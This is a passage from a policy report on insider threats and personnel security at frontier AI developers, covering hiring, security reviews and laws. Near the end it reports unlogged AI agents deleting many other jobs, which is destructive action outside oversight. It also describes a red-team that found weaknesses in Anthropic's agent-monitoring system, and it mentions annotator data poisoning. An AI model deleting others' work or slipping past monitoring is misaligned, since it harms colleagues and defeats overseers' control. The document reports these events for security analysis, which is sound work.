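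The Financial Times, as summarised by Constantin, reports that Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. Anthropic also has a national security advisory council, whose members include the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. The company has warned investors about false applicants and pressure on staff, but these warnings do not commit it to any particular defence.

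### OpenAI

OpenAI's published safety framework requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. This commitment is broader than Anthropic's because it has no exception for people with access to the weights, but it is much less specific.

OpenAI has put former government security officials in senior positions. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, joined its board in 2024. In August 2025 the company hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security.

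Constantin also relays a Financial Times report, citing a person familiar with the company's plans, that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meeting rooms for visitors are in a separate area from private ones, with different access rules. It is unclear how many of these measures were in place when Alfozan allegedly hid his recorder.

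Former employees told Reuters in November 2026 that the recorder had not surprised them. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, including with top executives and the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote publicly that competition was too tense for AI leaders to "sacrifice velocity for security".

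Their main worry was how much any employee could read. Besides the shared code repository, OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing code, and on Slack, its internal chat service, according to AsiaOne. The worry had some basis, since a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

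The employees' complaint was largely about algorithmic insights, so OpenAI's reply that it keeps its weights elsewhere does not address it. OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources also said that the company had restricted access to sensitive research. This addresses the complaint, though outsiders cannot tell how many people still have access.

OpenAI also appears to have changed its priorities. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. A spokesperson said that OpenAI invests heavily in protecting against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. Five sources gave similar accounts, and the reassignment suggests that management also saw a lot of work to do, though people who speak to journalists about old complaints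 may be unusually critical of their employer.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, which are among the twelve listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In 2025 Google DeepMind's framework recommended security levels based on RAND's scale, from the second level for some dangerous abilities to the fourth for a model that could fully automate AI research. Meta's framework calls for giving only a core research team access to a high-risk model. xAI wrote in 2025 that its security was enough to stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state from stealing critical model information.

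These commitments are mostly about protecting a model and do not specify how the company will choose or supervise the people around it. xAI's goal also covers only theft, not unauthorised changes such as the two that staff reportedly made to Grok's instructions in 2025. After the second incident, xAI promised in a public statement to tighten its review of such changes.

According to the Financial Times, Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park, California, that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval before they visit. This physical compartmentalisation also applies to executives, whom security staff often find hard to refuse.

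There is little public information about personnel security at these three companies, but that does not show that their protection is weak. Google had large security teams long before the current AI companies existed, yet Ding evaded its monitoring for well over a year, so size and experience do not guarantee strong protection either.

### Counterintelligence hiring

Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Reuters compiled these figures from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

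The figures are good evidence that the companies are making more effort, but they don't measure how well protected the companies are. They count people who join but not those who leave, and they ignore how many employees and contractors each team has to cover. A steep rise could mean that a company is ahead of its rivals or that it had neglected the problem for years. The work may also vary between jobs. For instance, Anthropic has advertised for a threat-intelligence engineer, who might spend more time tracking criminals' use of its models than looking for spies among its staff.

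Recruits may also be getting less experienced. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs Insite Risk Management, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. Even experts have limited power over the executives who employ them. Eric O'Neill, who used to work in FBI counterintelligence, told Fortune that colleagues need a way to step in when a boss will not listen. Hiring specialists, as Nvidia did with 16 of them, does not guarantee that any of them will have the authority to step in.

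*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes more informative measures, including the number of people with each level of access, how the company vets them, its record of security violations and its defences against social engineering. Unlike a count of new hires, these measures would show whether a company had sharply cut the number of people who can copy its weights. The guide recommends that companies report this information to regulators confidentially, because publishing it could help a malicious insider plan.

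### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones. Two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). EconoTimes gives the same rating (*Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) makes the slightly stronger claim that both companies are below level three. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report.

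RAND wrote the standard, and Anthropic says RAND also carried out the assessments, without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because a reviewer without internal access can study published policies, interview former staff and look for exposed systems, but cannot test whether an engineer could bypass the two-person rule or whether a vendor checks its annotators. Such a review could miss both hidden weaknesses and defences that a company keeps secret.

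Anthropic's own documents state a lower aim for insiders than RAND's third level, which covers insiders with real access. Anthropic puts insiders who can reach the weights out of scope. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the two companies were "not even fully" at the third level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the industry, rates the leading companies' security slightly higher, as broadly equivalent to level three.

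The reported findings focus on hackers. Faisal's main point about staff, that sophisticated insiders are excluded, comes from Anthropic's August document, not from the reviewers. A company just below level three might lack proper screening, or it might screen well but lack an unrelated technical control. A security manager therefore cannot tell from the rating alone whether to spend more on people or on networks. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks that the companies could do much more to protect themselves and that the government should require it.

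At least one outside reviewer did get inside access. An employee of METR spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's AI models when its own staff use them, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them. The system monitors AI agents more than people, but an employee who wanted to misuse an agent would have to get past it. It still does not cover all employees or all work on sensitive computer clusters. One employee's AI use was not being logged, and Anthropic discovered this gap only after agents that employee had started deleted a large number of other jobs.

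Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports. As of August 2026 it had not done so, according to The Next Web.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has the most specific rules on staff. Companies that sign it promise to protect against insider threats and to describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office. The code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model weights or to the systems that control this access. It also calls for training in recognising and reporting insider threats, and checks on training data for signs of tampering.

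The code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is much less specific about staff than the code.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or changes by people inside or outside the company. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company can therefore comply without vetting anyone, provided it has not promised to.

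This gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that publishes a strict vetting policy and breaks it could face a penalty, while one with a vague policy would be safer. Defenders of disclosure can reply that it at least makes weak promises visible. Anthropic's exclusion of people with access to the weights, for example, became a public issue because the company had written it down.

SB 53 also bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents and who report certain dangers. This whistleblower protection does not cover outside contractors. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. But a theft of weights counts as one of these incidents only if it leads to death or injury, so the state might never learn of a theft that hurts nobody. The EU code covers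 thefts of weights whether or not anyone is hurt.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that California is still deciding how to implement the law and that its choices will affect AI policy elsewhere. State officials could, for example, ask developers how many people can copy their weights.

US federal law has no general requirement that AI developers vet their staff. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal oversight, says that a handful of companies write their own rules and that there is no agreed set of safeguards for each level of risk. It would have federal agencies publish such a set within six months and would place independent examiners inside the companies, as bank regulators do in banks. These examiners could check whether staff follow the two-person rule, which RAND could not check from outside. Some federal customers already set personnel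 rules for the people who use a model. Everyone who uses Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security work, must hold at least a Secret clearance, but that requirement does not cover the annotators who helped train the underlying model.

None of these measures directly requires a developer to vet its annotators. The EU code's background checks cover contractors only if they could access unreleased weights or the systems that protect them, which annotators seldom can. Its checks for tampering apply to annotators' work and might catch a clumsy attempt at poisoning. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover suppliers' staff only as far as the developer's own plan does. A developer could close much of this gap by including its labelling vendors in that plan, which it would then be legally required to follow.
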